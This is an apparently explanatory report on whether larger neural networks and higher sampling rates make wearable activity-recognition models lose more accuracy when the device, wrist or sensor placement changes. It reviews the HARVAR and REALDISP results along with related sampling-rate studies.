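# Do larger neural networks and higher input sampling rates make models less robust to input shift?

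## What do model complexity, sampling rate and input shift mean here?

Machine-learning models usually do worse on data that differ from their training data. A program that recognises walking from the motion of one smartwatch may make more mistakes on another brand of watch, and a program that reads heart traces from one hospital may do worse at another. The loss in accuracy varies a lot between models, and engineers want to know which design choices increase it. Two that might are the size of the neural network and the number of sensor measurements it receives per second. Khaked, Oishi and colleagues (2025) reported in *In Shift and In Variance*, a study of wrist-worn sensors, that networks needing more computation tended to lose more accuracy when the device or its position changed. They counted both a larger network and a higher measurement rate as adding computation.

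The question contains two claims, one about network size and one about input sampling rate. Testing either requires clear definitions, because "complexity", "shift" and "robustness" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

### Input shift

An activity recogniser is a program that reads a motion sensor and outputs a label such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The sensor is usually an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. The program cuts the readings into windows, typically a few seconds long, and labels each one. Suppose a team trains a neural network for this task on recordings from one model of watch, and the network's users then buy a different one.

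The new watch gives different numbers for the same movement. White, Finnegan and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of raw accelerometry data from ActiGraph, Apple Watch, Garmin, and Fitbit*, fixed ten devices of each brand to a mechanical shaker table and put them all through the same known motions. The average reading, in thousandths of the Earth's gravity, was 23.8 for the Garmin, 32.7 for the Apple Watch, 46.1 for the Fitbit and 54.4 for the ActiGraph, a research device. The brands also recorded at different rates, from 25 to 100 readings per second. A network receives only the numbers, so what it learned about walking from one watch's readings may not fit another's.

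Input shift (also "distribution shift") is a difference of this kind between the inputs in training and the inputs in later use. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, put it formally. They describe each source of data by a probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and a shift occurs when the distribution in testing differs from the one in training. A new user, device, body position or recording protocol counts, because it changes the process that generates the data. Converting the same readings from one unit to another does not. (A network trained on one unit would still fail on the other, but that is a bug someone can fix with one multiplication.)

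Input shifts vary in size. Napoli and Borin trained a simple classifier to tell pairs of phone datasets apart and scored the separation from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). Moving the phone to another part of the body, with the same people and device, gave an average of 0.91. Changing the people, device and protocol while keeping roughly the same position gave 0.78. Moving a sensor can therefore shift the data more than changing the other three together.

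*Smart Devices are Different* (2015) documented that differences in hardware can hurt activity recognition, using 36 phones and watches of 13 models. *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a survey by Cai, Guo and colleagues, cites a 42.4% drop in accuracy under mixed shifts. But changing devices doesn't always have a large effect. For *Comparing two wrist-worn accelerometers (Axivity AX3 and Matrix 003)* (2025), older adults in Britain and China wore both devices on the same wrist, and researchers ran the same machine-learning algorithms on both recordings. Estimates of sedentary time and sleep duration agreed to within 10%, but the margins for moderate-to-vigorous activity were about 18% in the British group and 28% in the Chinese group. The researchers didn't record what the wearers were doing, so these figures measure agreement between the watches and don't directly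 measure accuracy.

In this report, "shift" always means a change in the distribution of the inputs. In research on image networks, it often means that the picture has moved a few pixels sideways, and "shift invariance" means that the output stays the same when this happens. The equivalent for a watch would be a window that starts a tenth of a second later.

"Robustness" can also mean stability across random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) use it this way in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*. They ran each of 186 experiments 100 times, changing only the seed, and found no systematic effect of model size on how much the results varied. This doesn't tell us whether model size affects robustness to input shift, because all the runs could agree and still fail on data from a new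 watch.

### Parameters, MACs and depth

People call a network complex when it has many parameters, has many layers, or needs a lot of computation. These quantities often increase together, but one can increase without the others.

Parameters are the numbers the network learns in training. Multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) measure the computation needed for one prediction. Each MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Depth is the number of layers the signal passes through one after another.

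A small convolutional layer, which slides short filters along the signal, shows how parameter count and MAC count differ. In this example, the layer has ten filters, each covering five consecutive readings on all three axes. Each filter has 5 × 3 = 15 weights and one additive constant, so the layer has 160 parameters. It performs 150 MACs at each position along the window, one for each weight. If zeros pad the ends so that there is one position per reading, a window of 128 readings takes 128 × 150 = 19,200 MACs and a window of 200 readings takes 30,000. The layer has 160 parameters in both cases because the filters are the same.

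| Network | Depth | Parameters | MACs, 128 readings | MACs, 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 10 filters | 1 | 160 | 19,200 | 30,000 |
| One layer, 20 filters | 1 | 320 | 38,400 | 60,000 |
| Two layers, 10 filters each | 2 | 670 | 83,200 | 130,000 |

Down the table, the network gets wider or deeper, and both parameters and MACs go up. Across the last two columns, only the input grows. In real networks too, a larger input can raise MACs without adding parameters. TinyHAR, the smallest of the three networks that Khaked and colleagues tested, has 24,864 parameters whatever the sensor, but needs 1.53 million MACs for a two-second window of 128 readings and 2.53 million for one of 200. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a higher image resolution likewise increases computation but leaves the parameter count unchanged.

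(This is not a law of nature. A layer that connects every reading in the window to every output with its own weight does gain parameters when the window gets longer. And in a layer that compares every time step with every other, as self-attention over time does, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.)

Published counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs) are not always comparable, because some authors count a multiplication and its addition as two operations and others count them as one. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives the example of multiplying two lists of *n* numbers pairwise and summing the results. This takes *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, which is 2*n* − 1 FLOPs by the first convention and *n* by the second. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists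 this inconsistency among the measure's drawbacks. Even with careful counting, parameter counts and operation counts can rank the same models in opposite orders, as *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows. A statement like "more complex models fall further" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure of complexity.

### Sampling rate, the Nyquist limit and aliasing

The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz). The two kinds of wristband in the study by Khaked and colleagues recorded at 100 Hz and 64 Hz, so a two-second window held 200 readings from the first and 128 from the second. These wristbands can serve as the old watch and the new watch in the running example.

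A higher sampling rate also lets the signal represent faster movements, up to the Nyquist limit, which is half the sampling rate. This limit is 50 Hz for the first watch and 32 Hz for the second, so only the first can correctly record a 40 Hz vibration.

The extra frequencies captured by faster sampling may not be useful. *Self-supervised Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using 700,000 Person-days of Wearable Data* (2022) reduced wrist recordings from rates such as 100 Hz to 30 Hz, on the grounds that most human activities have frequencies below 10 Hz. At 30 Hz the Nyquist limit is 15 Hz, which leaves some margin. If that is right, much of what a 100 Hz watch records between 32 and 50 Hz is something other than the activity, perhaps strap rattle or sensor noise, though a network may still learn from it.

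Resampling converts a signal from one rate to another. To run a network that expects 200 readings per window on the 64 Hz watch, an engineer can stretch each window from 128 readings to 200, for example by taking new values along straight lines drawn between neighbouring readings. The window then has the right length, but it still contains no information about movements between 32 and 50 Hz, because the watch never captured any.

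Going the other way, from 200 readings to 128, has a trap in it. A vibration above the new Nyquist limit does not simply vanish when the samples become too sparse to follow it. It turns up as a false, slower vibration, which is aliasing. The false frequency is

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - N f_s|$$

where $f$ is the true frequency, $f_s$ the sampling rate and $N$ the whole number that brings the result below the Nyquist limit. The 40 Hz vibration, sampled 64 times a second, appears at |40 − 64| = 24 Hz, and nothing in the samples distinguishes it from a real movement at 24 Hz. The remedy is a low-pass filter, which removes the fast components before the rate goes down.

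Aliasing can also happen when a sensor records a signal. *WearID* (2020), which gives the formula above, used a watch whose motion sensor sampled at 200 Hz and so had a Nyquist limit of 100 Hz. The sensor had no low-pass filter to remove higher frequencies before the signal was digitized, so sounds above 100 Hz appeared in the motion data as aliases. By the formula, a 250 Hz tone would appear at 50 Hz.

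Resampling lets a watch record at a different rate from the network's input. *HeteroWear* (Mohammadpour and Shaeri, 2026) resamples every sensor stream to 128 readings, regardless of its original rate, and gives the network the original rate separately. In such a system, a faster sensor doesn't increase the number of MACs in the network.

### Measuring the fall

To find out how much the new watch hurts, researchers need a score, a fair way to hold out test data, and a subtraction.

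F1 is a common score in this field. Suppose the test data contain 100 windows of walking, and the network labels 90 windows as walking, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 72/90 = 0.80, its recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72), or about 0.76. When one class is rare, a network can miss most of it and still have high accuracy, but its F1 for that class will be low. For example, if two thirds of the windows are not walking, a network that never predicts walking has an accuracy of 67% and an F1 for walking of zero.

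The usual way to hold out data is leave-one-subject-out testing. With 16 participants, the researchers train on 15 and test on the one left out, repeat this until each participant has been left out once, and average the scores. This prevents a network from scoring well by memorising the gait of the person it is tested on. In the watch example, they would train on participants 2 to 16 wearing the old watch, then test on participant 1, once with the old watch and once with the new.

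The test with the old watch gives the in-distribution score, which is performance on new data from the same source as the training data. "Same source" here means the same watch in the same position. The test with the new watch gives the score under shift, and the fall is the in-distribution score minus the score under shift. The wearer is new in both tests, which is already a kind of shift because people move differently, so the fall measures what the change of watch adds.

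For their subtraction, Khaked and colleagues instead keep the test watch fixed and compare a network trained on that watch with one trained on the other. This cancels any difference in how hard the two watches' data are to classify, but the comparison then involves two trained networks instead of one.

A model whose score falls further can still be the better choice. Suppose model A scores 95 on the old watch and 75 on the new one, while model B scores 85 and 72. A falls by 20 points and B by 13, but A is still the better choice for the new watch by three points. The size of the fall matters more to someone who wants to know how far to trust a laboratory test result, or what training did to the network. Better models also have more room to fall, since a model that guesses at random has no accuracy to lose when the watch changes beyond what chance gives it.

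Research on self-driving cars has an example of this. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) tested programs that predict where road users will be in a few seconds. One shift removed irrelevant road users from the scenes that had the most of them. A naive predictor, which had no map and no information about other road users, saw its error in the final position rise from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, or 12%. The error of Wayformer, a network with 15 million parameters, rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or 21%. The naive predictor's error rose by a smaller percentage because it was already much larger, but it rose more than twice as much in metres. In the following chapters, a fall is the plain difference in score unless the text gives a percentage. A later chapter introduces effective robustness, which corrects for the starting score.

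Researchers can also measure the shift itself, without any classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, works as follows. Choose a function that assigns a number to every window, average it over the old watch's windows and over the new watch's, and subtract. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. In practice a kernel $k$, a formula for how similar two windows are, stands in for the family:

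$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] - 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random windows from the old watch, $y$ and $y'$ are random windows from the new one, and $E$ is the average. If windows from different watches resemble each other as much as windows from the same watch do, the terms cancel. Gretton and colleagues proved that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A kernel built from second-degree polynomials cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance. MMD also doesn't reflect what a particular network relies on, so the performance of two networks can fall by very different amounts under the same MMD.

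### Two claims

There are two claims to test, and either could be true without the other. The first is that input shift reduces performance more in larger networks. The second is that it reduces performance more in networks whose inputs are sampled at a higher rate.

A correlation between MACs and the fall in performance wouldn't show what caused the fall, because a larger network and a higher sampling rate both raise MACs. Adding layers gives the network more parameters without changing the data. Raising the sampling rate doesn't change the number of parameters in a convolutional network, but each window contains more samples and may include fast vibrations that were absent before. If the training and testing rates differ, someone also has to resample the data, which can itself lower performance. And when the two rates come from two brands of watch, the sensors' sensitivity and noise differ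 too, which could also contribute to the fall.

A clean test of whether larger networks are less robust to input shift varies only the network and keeps the recordings and sampling rate fixed. The cleanest test of sampling rate starts with one set of high-rate recordings, filters and resamples them to several lower rates, and trains the same network at each rate, with training and test data always at the same rate. A higher rate still brings both a longer input and more high-frequency content, so separating their effects takes a further control, such as a low-rate recording stretched to the longer length.

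## What did the 2025 wearable-sensor study find?

An activity recogniser can fail because the wearer is new or because the sensor is a different product, sits at a different angle, or has moved to the other wrist. Earlier experiments often changed several of these at once. In one that Khaked and colleagues cite, researchers trained a network on phones at the waist and tested it on watches at the wrist. Its accuracy was 45%, but nobody could tell how much the change of device and the change of position had each lowered it.

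Khaked and colleagues therefore recorded a dataset, HARVAR (Human Activity Recognition Variability), to study these changes one at a time. They also ran tests on REALDISP, an older dataset of fitness exercises in which position and angle change together. They wanted to measure how much each kind of change reduces performance and whether MMD can predict the reduction. They also found a link between computation and the reduction, but they didn't design the experiment to test it.

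### The recordings

Each of the 16 participants wore five wristbands. The right wrist had an Empatica Embrace Plus, an upright Bluesense and a second Bluesense turned by 45 degrees. The left wrist had one Empatica and one upright Bluesense. The Bluesense devices took 100 readings per second and the Empaticas took 64. Because all five recorded at the same time, a difference between two recordings from one wrist comes from the devices and how they sat on the arm, not from the person walking differently.

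The participants, aged 21 to 74, walked on a treadmill for ten minutes, two minutes at each of five speeds from 3.2 to 6.4 km/h. They also spent about twenty minutes preparing a simple salad. The networks labeled two-second windows of accelerometer readings as walking or not walking, which in practice meant distinguishing treadmill walking from salad-making. Khaked and colleagues chose this task because it is easy, since people differ less in how they walk than in how they do more complicated activities.

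The researchers used leave-one-subject-out testing and trained each network on one sensor at a time. They shuffled the training windows and held out a tenth of them to decide when to stop training. Because the held-out windows came from the same people and device as the rest, stopping early could limit how much a network memorised individual windows, but it couldn't reveal that the network was learning quirks of the device.

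### The three networks

All three networks begin with four convolutional layers whose filters cover five readings each. DeepConvLSTM has 64 filters in each of these layers, followed by a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which processes the window step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Attend and Discriminate also has 64 filters per layer and a similar memory layer, and it applies self-attention both between the sensor's channels and over time. TinyHAR has mostly the same kinds of parts as Attend and Discriminate, but they are smaller, with 20 filters per layer and 40 units in the memory layer, compared with 128 units in the other two networks.

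| Network | Parameters | MACs at 64 Hz (128 readings) | MACs at 100 Hz (200 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyHAR | 24,864 | 1.53 million | 2.53 million |
| DeepConvLSTM | 227,138 | 13.3 million | 21.9 million |
| Attend and Discriminate | 297,412 | 51.2 million | 83.6 million |

Raising the sampling rate from 64 to 100 Hz multiplies the MACs by about 1.6 and leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Switching from TinyHAR to Attend and Discriminate multiplies the MACs by about 33 and the number of parameters by 12.

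Khaked and colleagues attribute higher complexity to a faster sensor or to "a larger network with more layers", but the larger networks in their study don't always have more layers. TinyHAR is lighter than DeepConvLSTM because its layers are narrow, yet the paper lists ten layers for TinyHAR and five for DeepConvLSTM, not counting the final output layer in either. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether depth itself makes a network fragile.

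### What each change cost

Without any shift, the three networks were about equally good. In the orientation tests they all had an F1 of around 0.86, and their in-distribution scores hardly depended on which sensor supplied the data. Changing the wrist or the device produced these falls, averaged over the three networks:

| What changed | Training data | Test data | Average fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
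| Wrist | Bluesense, 100 Hz | Bluesense, 100 Hz | 0.45 |
| Wrist | Empatica, 64 Hz | Empatica, 64 Hz | 0.12 |
| Device | Bluesense, 100 Hz | Empatica, stretched from 128 to 200 readings | 0.35 |
| Device | Empatica, 64 Hz | Bluesense, reduced from 200 to 128 readings | 0.17 |

After a change of wrist with the Bluesense, the networks' F1 fell by 0.45, from about 0.86 to about 0.41, which is roughly what guessing would give. About a third of the windows were walking, so a coin toss for each window would have a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.40. This makes the networks hard to compare, since three networks that are all guessing will look equally robust whatever their size.

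Turning the sensor did much less harm. When the networks were trained on data from the tilted Bluesense and tested on data from the upright one, all three stayed above 0.81, and none fell significantly. (A fall is significant here if a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty when the change had no real effect.) When they were trained on upright data and tested on tilted data, DeepConvLSTM dropped below 0.80, but not significantly. TinyHAR dropped below 0.75, as did Attend and Discriminate, and both falls were significant.

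Some wearers affected the results more than the choice of wristband did. Participants 2, 4 and 9 held the treadmill's rails, which kept their arms fairly still. In the Empatica wrist test that Khaked and colleagues broke down by person, these three had F1 scores of about 0.4. When one of them was the test subject, the training data contained two other people who held the rails and 13 who didn't. Participants 1, 3 and 5 got better results from a network trained on the opposite wrist. The Empatica's average fall of 0.12 therefore combines people for whom changing wrists mattered a lot, people it helped, and people whose walking the networks could hardly recognise.

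### Sensors that people put on themselves

REALDISP comes from Banos, Toth and colleagues (2014), in *Dealing with the Effects of Sensor Displacement in Wearable Activity Recognition*. They recorded 17 volunteers who wore nine sensors while doing 33 exercises. The volunteers did the exercises once after placing some of the sensors themselves, and once with every sensor in its intended ("ideal") place. Khaked and colleagues trained and tested their three networks on the lower-arm sensors, one arm at a time.

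With ideal placement in both training and testing, the average F1 was 0.76 on the right arm and 0.78 on the left. Networks trained on the self-placed recordings scored 0.44 and 0.55 on the same ideal test data, drops of 0.32 and 0.23. The drop was significant for all three networks.

Self-placed data can still be useful for training. The worst result came from training on ideal placement and testing on self-placed sensors, which is close to what happens when a company trains a recogniser in its laboratory and then sells it. Networks trained on self-placed sensors did better on the same self-placed test data. Khaked and colleagues think the variety in the self-placed data made these networks more robust, and they point out that training on self-placed data and testing on ideal data also worked better than the reverse. That second comparison is weaker evidence because the two test sets differ,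 and the ideal one may be easier to classify.

These falls are also larger than expected. Banos and colleagues explain that each volunteer placed only three of the nine sensors, and a specialist placed the other six. If the self-placed sensors were spread evenly over the body, fewer than six of the 17 volunteers placed any given arm sensor themselves. Most of the "self-placed" recordings from that arm would then come from a sensor in its proper position, so a network trained on them should have done better on ideal test data than it did. Perhaps more volunteers placed the arm sensors than an even spread implies, or something else differed between the two runs (the self-placed run always came first).

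Three of the four researchers later tested the idea that variety in training helps. In *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition*, Oishi, Birch and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulation to produce extra training data with altered movements, sensor placements and hardware noise. On three datasets, including REALDISP, this raised F1 by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and by up to 13, compared with the usual method of distorting the signals with simple formulas. It could also match that method with up to 60% fewer people in the training data. These results fit the REALDISP finding, but they concern training data and don't show whether a smaller network would have benefited less from the simulated data.

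### The explanations that Khaked and colleagues propose

The falls needed explaining because MMD had failed to predict some of them. It worked well for the wrist tests, where changing wrists caused a much larger increase in MMD for the Bluesense data than for the Empatica data, and also a much larger fall. But in the device tests, training on Bluesense and testing on Empatica led to a smaller increase in MMD and a larger fall than the reverse.

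Khaked and colleagues put this down first to the sampling rates. A network trained at 100 Hz may have come to depend on fast components of the signal, and stretching a 64 Hz recording to the right length can't supply them. A network trained at 64 Hz never had those components and doesn't miss them. (They interpolated without a filter, though, so aliasing may have kept some of the fast components in the reduced recordings.)

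As a second explanation, they "assumed" that more complex models "learn finer features" and become "more prone to overfitting". This would apply whether the complexity came from a larger network or a higher sampling rate. They added that "further tests are required to confirm this", and that more training data might make the complex models more robust. They worded their conclusions more firmly, writing that models with more MACs "tended to perform worse" under shift, as the device tests showed.

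The study's baseline tests, which left the sensor unchanged, give mild evidence that the larger networks did not overfit to the 15 people they trained on. If they had, they should have done worse than TinyHAR on the sixteenth person, and they didn't. They could still have overfitted to the device, which these tests would not have exposed. The study did not measure overfitting directly, for example by comparing each network's score on its training data with its score on new data.

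Khaked and colleagues cite one earlier result in support. In *Improving Deep Learning for HAR with shallow LSTMs*, Bock and Moeller (2021) removed one of the two LSTM layers from DeepConvLSTM and compared the two versions on five activity datasets. The smaller version did better on all five, by up to 11.7% in F1, and trained in as little as about half the time. This is good evidence that a smaller network can score higher, but the comparison didn't test what happens when the sensor changes, so it isn't evidence that a smaller network's score falls less.

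### Did larger networks really fall further?

Khaked and colleagues report the trend with MACs, but they say in the same passage that statistical tests showed no significant difference between the three networks. They give no correlation, slope or confidence interval for the trend. Three networks at two sampling rates give only six MAC counts, so even a clear pattern would be weak evidence.

The tests that changed only the wrist or the angle are the most useful ones here, because all three networks then trained and tested on the same recordings at the same rate. They show no steady order:

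- After the Bluesense changed wrists, all three networks fell significantly, to roughly the level of guessing.
- In one of the two Empatica wrist tests, only DeepConvLSTM fell significantly. In the other, the clearest fall was that of Attend and Discriminate.
- When the Bluesense went from upright to tilted, the lightest and the heaviest network fell significantly. DeepConvLSTM, which needs almost nine times as many MACs as TinyHAR, did not.

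The Empatica results slightly support the idea that lighter networks are more robust, and the tilt result counts against it. Neither is strong evidence. A significant fall in one network and a non-significant fall in another do not show that the two networks differ significantly. The study also had only 16 participants, three of whom the networks could barely classify, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

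The effects also weren't proportional to the increases in MACs. Replacing TinyHAR with Attend and Discriminate multiplied the MACs by 33 and made no significant difference. Training on data from a Bluesense instead of an Empatica multiplied them by only 1.6, yet the fall in the device tests went from 0.17 to 0.35. If more computation caused the fall, the first change should have had the larger effect. It seems more likely that something about the Bluesense data was responsible, and that MACs rose alongside it.

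A later experiment on REALDISP included two of the same networks. Baek, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts*, trained TinyHAR and the original two-LSTM version of DeepConvLSTM on all nine sensors. They then tested them in two ways. In one, they rotated each sensor's readings by a random angle in software. In the other, they used recordings for which an instructor had physically moved and turned some of the sensors. The scores are F1 averaged over the activities, out of 100:

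| Network | Ordinary test | Rotated in software | Fall | Physically moved | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyHAR | 88.1 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 72.6 | 15.6 |
| DeepConvLSTM | 87.0 | 53.4 | 33.6 | 67.7 | 19.3 |

TinyHAR fell less when the sensors moved and slightly more when they only rotated. On the three other datasets that Baek and colleagues used, it fell more than DeepConvLSTM under rotation twice and less once, although it had the higher score after rotation on all three. The result for moved sensors is the better one for TinyHAR, but it comes from only three volunteers. (The ordinary score is also an average that includes the recordings with moved sensors, so both falls in the last column are a little too small.)

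In the same experiment, more computation did not always make a network less robust. Baek and colleagues built a network, TRI-HAR, that uses extra computation to protect against shift. Its output mathematically cannot change when someone rotates a sensor. On an ordinary processor, TRI-HAR took 67 milliseconds to make a prediction from three sensors, compared with about 2 for a standard convolutional network and 1 for a very light one. Rotation did not reduce its performance. When the sensors physically moved, its performance fell by 6.7 points, compared with 19.5 for the standard network and 10.9 for the light one.

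The HARVAR results show only that, on an easy task with few participants, a network with 33 times the computation was no more robust than a small one. Khaked and colleagues recommend TinyHAR largely for this reason, and the recommendation is sensible for a battery-powered wristband whether or not larger networks lose more performance under input shift. The results suggest that they do, but Khaked and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to reveal differences between the networks.

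### Did the higher sampling rate cause the larger falls?

Performance fell by 0.45 and 0.35 for networks trained on the 100 Hz device, and by 0.12 and 0.17 for those trained on the 64 Hz device. At first glance, the evidence for an effect of sampling rate seems stronger than the evidence for an effect of network size.

But every 100 Hz recording in HARVAR came from a Bluesense and every 64 Hz recording from an Empatica. Other differences between the devices, such as the measuring range and noise that Khaked and colleagues list in their preprint, could have caused the same drops in performance. Because the study has only one product at each sampling rate, adding more wearers would not separate the effect of sampling rate from these other differences.

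The change of wrist is the more interesting comparison because it involved no resampling. Training and test windows had the same length and frequency range, so missing high frequencies cannot explain why the Bluesense networks' performance fell so sharply. The networks could have learned fast vibrations that are specific to one wrist. A simpler possible explanation is the size of the shift. Changing wrists shifted the Bluesense data more than the Empatica data, as measured by MMD, and a larger shift can be expected to reduce any network's performance more.

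Even that MMD comparison doesn't treat the two brands quite equally. Khaked and colleagues calculated MMD between randomly chosen stretches of 100 readings and averaged the result over 50,000 draws. A hundred readings last one second on the Bluesense and about 1.6 seconds on the Empatica, so the Empatica stretches covered more walking. It would be useful to know whether the gap remains when the stretches last equally long.

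The device tests change at least three things at once. On the Empatica test data, the fall of 0.35 combines the effects of training on a different device, using a longer input and stretching the test windows, which the baseline network received unstretched. In the opposite test, on Bluesense data, the network trained on Empatica data has the shorter input, and the test windows are reduced instead of stretched.

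The sampling rate also changes what a convolutional filter covers. A filter five readings long spans 50 milliseconds at 100 Hz and 78 at 64 Hz. After four such layers, each moving two readings at a time, one output depends on

$$1 + 4 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 61$$

readings. That is about 0.6 seconds of movement at 100 Hz and 0.95 seconds at 64 Hz. At an ordinary walking pace an arm takes roughly a second to swing forward and back, so the convolutional layers of the 64 Hz networks could take in nearly a whole swing, and those of the 100 Hz networks only a little over half of one. The later layers combine information from the whole window, which may make up for this. Still, a network trained at the higher rate with the same filters is working with shorter pieces of the movement, and that could affect its robustness without any fast vibrations being involved.

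The tilt tests are evidence against a general effect of the sampling rate. Both sensors in these tests ran at 100 Hz, and the networks lost little performance in one direction and a moderate amount in the other. The problem with the Bluesense-trained networks didn't make them fragile to every change.

REALDISP can't show whether higher sampling rates make models less robust, because Banos and colleagues recorded every sensor at 50 Hz. It does show that accuracy can fall sharply at sampling rates well below 100 Hz, even without neural networks. Banos and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on a few hand-crafted features from ideally placed sensors. When they tested these on sensors that participants had placed themselves, using one sensor at a time, accuracy fell by roughly 20 to 45 percentage points. On the ten-activity task, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels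 of the most similar training examples, fell by about 40 points when its only features were averages. With five kinds of feature, including the standard deviation and the extremes, it fell by about 25 points. More detailed information about the signal therefore made that classifier more robust, at least to this shift.

Khaked and colleagues could have separated some of these causes by training networks at both sampling rates on the Bluesense recordings alone. They could also have downsampled Bluesense test windows to 64 Hz and stretched them back to 200 readings, to measure how much the missing frequencies hurt a 100 Hz network's performance on the same device. The study shows that networks trained on Bluesense recordings were less robust to a new wrist or a new device than networks trained on Empatica recordings, and the sampling rate is one of several possible reasons.

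## Does the sampling rate matter when everything else stays the same?

HARVAR can't separate the effect of the sampling rate from that of the wristband brand. Other researchers avoid this problem by making copies of one set of recordings at lower sampling rates, then training and testing a separate model at each rate.

In most of these experiments, the sampling rate makes little difference over a wide range. Activity recognisers do about as well with 10 to 20 readings per second as with 50 or 100, and networks for heart signals do about as well with 100 as with 500. But many of the experiments test a model on data much like its training data, and the rate could change a model's score under shift without changing its in-distribution score. The few experiments with a real shift are therefore the most useful for this question.

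### From younger wearers to older ones

The strongest shift anyone has tested on wearables at several matched sampling rates is a difference in age. *Neural Network-Based Granular Activity Recognition from Accelerometers* (Bicer, Pope and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on 22 people with an average age of 39 and tested them on 18 people with an average age of 80, some of whom used walking aids. Everyone wore one accelerometer on the thigh and one on the lower back. Both recorded at 50 Hz, and the researchers downsampled the recordings to 25, 20, 15 and 10 Hz. The best network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM.

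Their main score was the weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each activity, giving common activities more weight. For new people from the younger group, it stayed close to 0.95 at every rate. For the older group, it was 0.94 at 15 Hz and 0.93 at the other four rates. The score therefore fell by about 0.02 between the younger and older groups, whether the network received 10 readings per second or 50.

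The results differ for stairs, which make up too little of the data to affect the weighted score much. At 50 Hz, the network's F1 in the older group was only 0.30 for climbing stairs and 0.35 for descending them. Going down to 10 Hz reduced these by 16% and 72%. The 72% must be a relative drop, since F1 started at only 0.35, and it leaves about 0.10. Going from 50 to 25 Hz made climbing 4% worse and descending 10% better, which looks more like noise than a trend. The lowest rate therefore gave the worst results on the activity where the change of wearers hurt most, the opposite of what we would expect if faster sampling made networks less robust.

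The experiment may not have isolated the sampling rate. Bicer and colleagues tuned the network separately for each rate, so its size may have varied. They also fixed the training windows at 200 readings. If they kept that number at 10 Hz, each window covered 20 seconds instead of 4, although a separate test with windows of 3,000 readings gave almost the same scores. For the older group, they chose each label by a vote among 22 trained networks, but they used a single network for each younger person. Voting usually improves accuracy, so the true fall is probably larger than 0.02. But they used voting at every rate, so it shouldn't favour one rate over another.

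### New wearers from the same group

A milder test changes only the person. For *Effects of Sampling Frequency on Human Activity Recognition with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers at Okayama University recorded 30 healthy people aged 19 to 23 at 100 Hz. They made copies of the recordings at 50, 25, 20, 10 and 1 Hz, and tested on one person at a time after training on the others. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, instead of a neural network. It received 156 hand-crafted features from each ten-second window, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the correlation between axes.

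Recognition stayed about as good as the sampling rate dropped to 10 Hz, then got worse for most activities at 1 Hz, especially brushing teeth. Nine of the ten classes had their best score below 100 Hz with the wrist sensor (for running, several rates including 100 Hz tied), and eight of the ten did with the chest sensor. These counts are roughly what chance would produce, so they are little evidence that 100 Hz is too fast. Five of the six rates are below 100 Hz, so about eight classes in ten would have their best score at one of them even if the rate made no difference.

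One advantage of the design is that the forest always gets 156 numbers, so a higher rate doesn't give it a longer input. However, the researchers made the slower copies by keeping every second, fifth or hundredth reading, without a low-pass filter. Fast vibrations above the new Nyquist limit therefore remain in the data as aliases and still add to features such as the standard deviation. The stable scores show that the forest needs few readings, but not how it would do without the fast vibrations.

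Two studies of neural networks did filter the signal first. Nguyen and Han, in *Impact of Sampling Rate on Deep Learning-based Human Activity Recognition*, used recordings of 18 activities from nine people. Villa and Casilari (2025), in *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate*, studied fall detection with volunteers who fell on purpose while wearing a waist sensor. The table gives accuracy in percent at the three highest rates the studies share. For the neural fall detectors, it gives the best of five training runs.

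| Task | Model | 20 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Convolutional network | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Activities | LSTM reading in both directions | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| Activities | Plain fully connected network | 93.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Falls | Convolutional network with LSTM, same design at every rate | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Falls | LSTM alone | 98.1 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
| Falls | Support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) | 93.1 | 91.4 | 90.8 |

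The convolutional activity network improved by 1.6 points from 20 to 100 Hz. It averages over all positions before its output layer, so it has the same number of parameters at every rate, and the gain can't come from a bigger network. The fall detectors got worse as the rate rose. The combined network's loss of 1.7 points amounts to six windows out of 360, all from two test subjects, so I consider it weak evidence.

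At 100 Hz, each four-second window has 400 readings, and the LSTM caught only 38% of the falls. A detector that never reported a fall would have been 75% accurate on the same data. Villa and Casilari suggest that the redundant readings cause overfitting and make it harder for the network to connect events over time. The network was tested on people from the same dataset, so its poor performance at 100 Hz did not depend on a change of device or setting.

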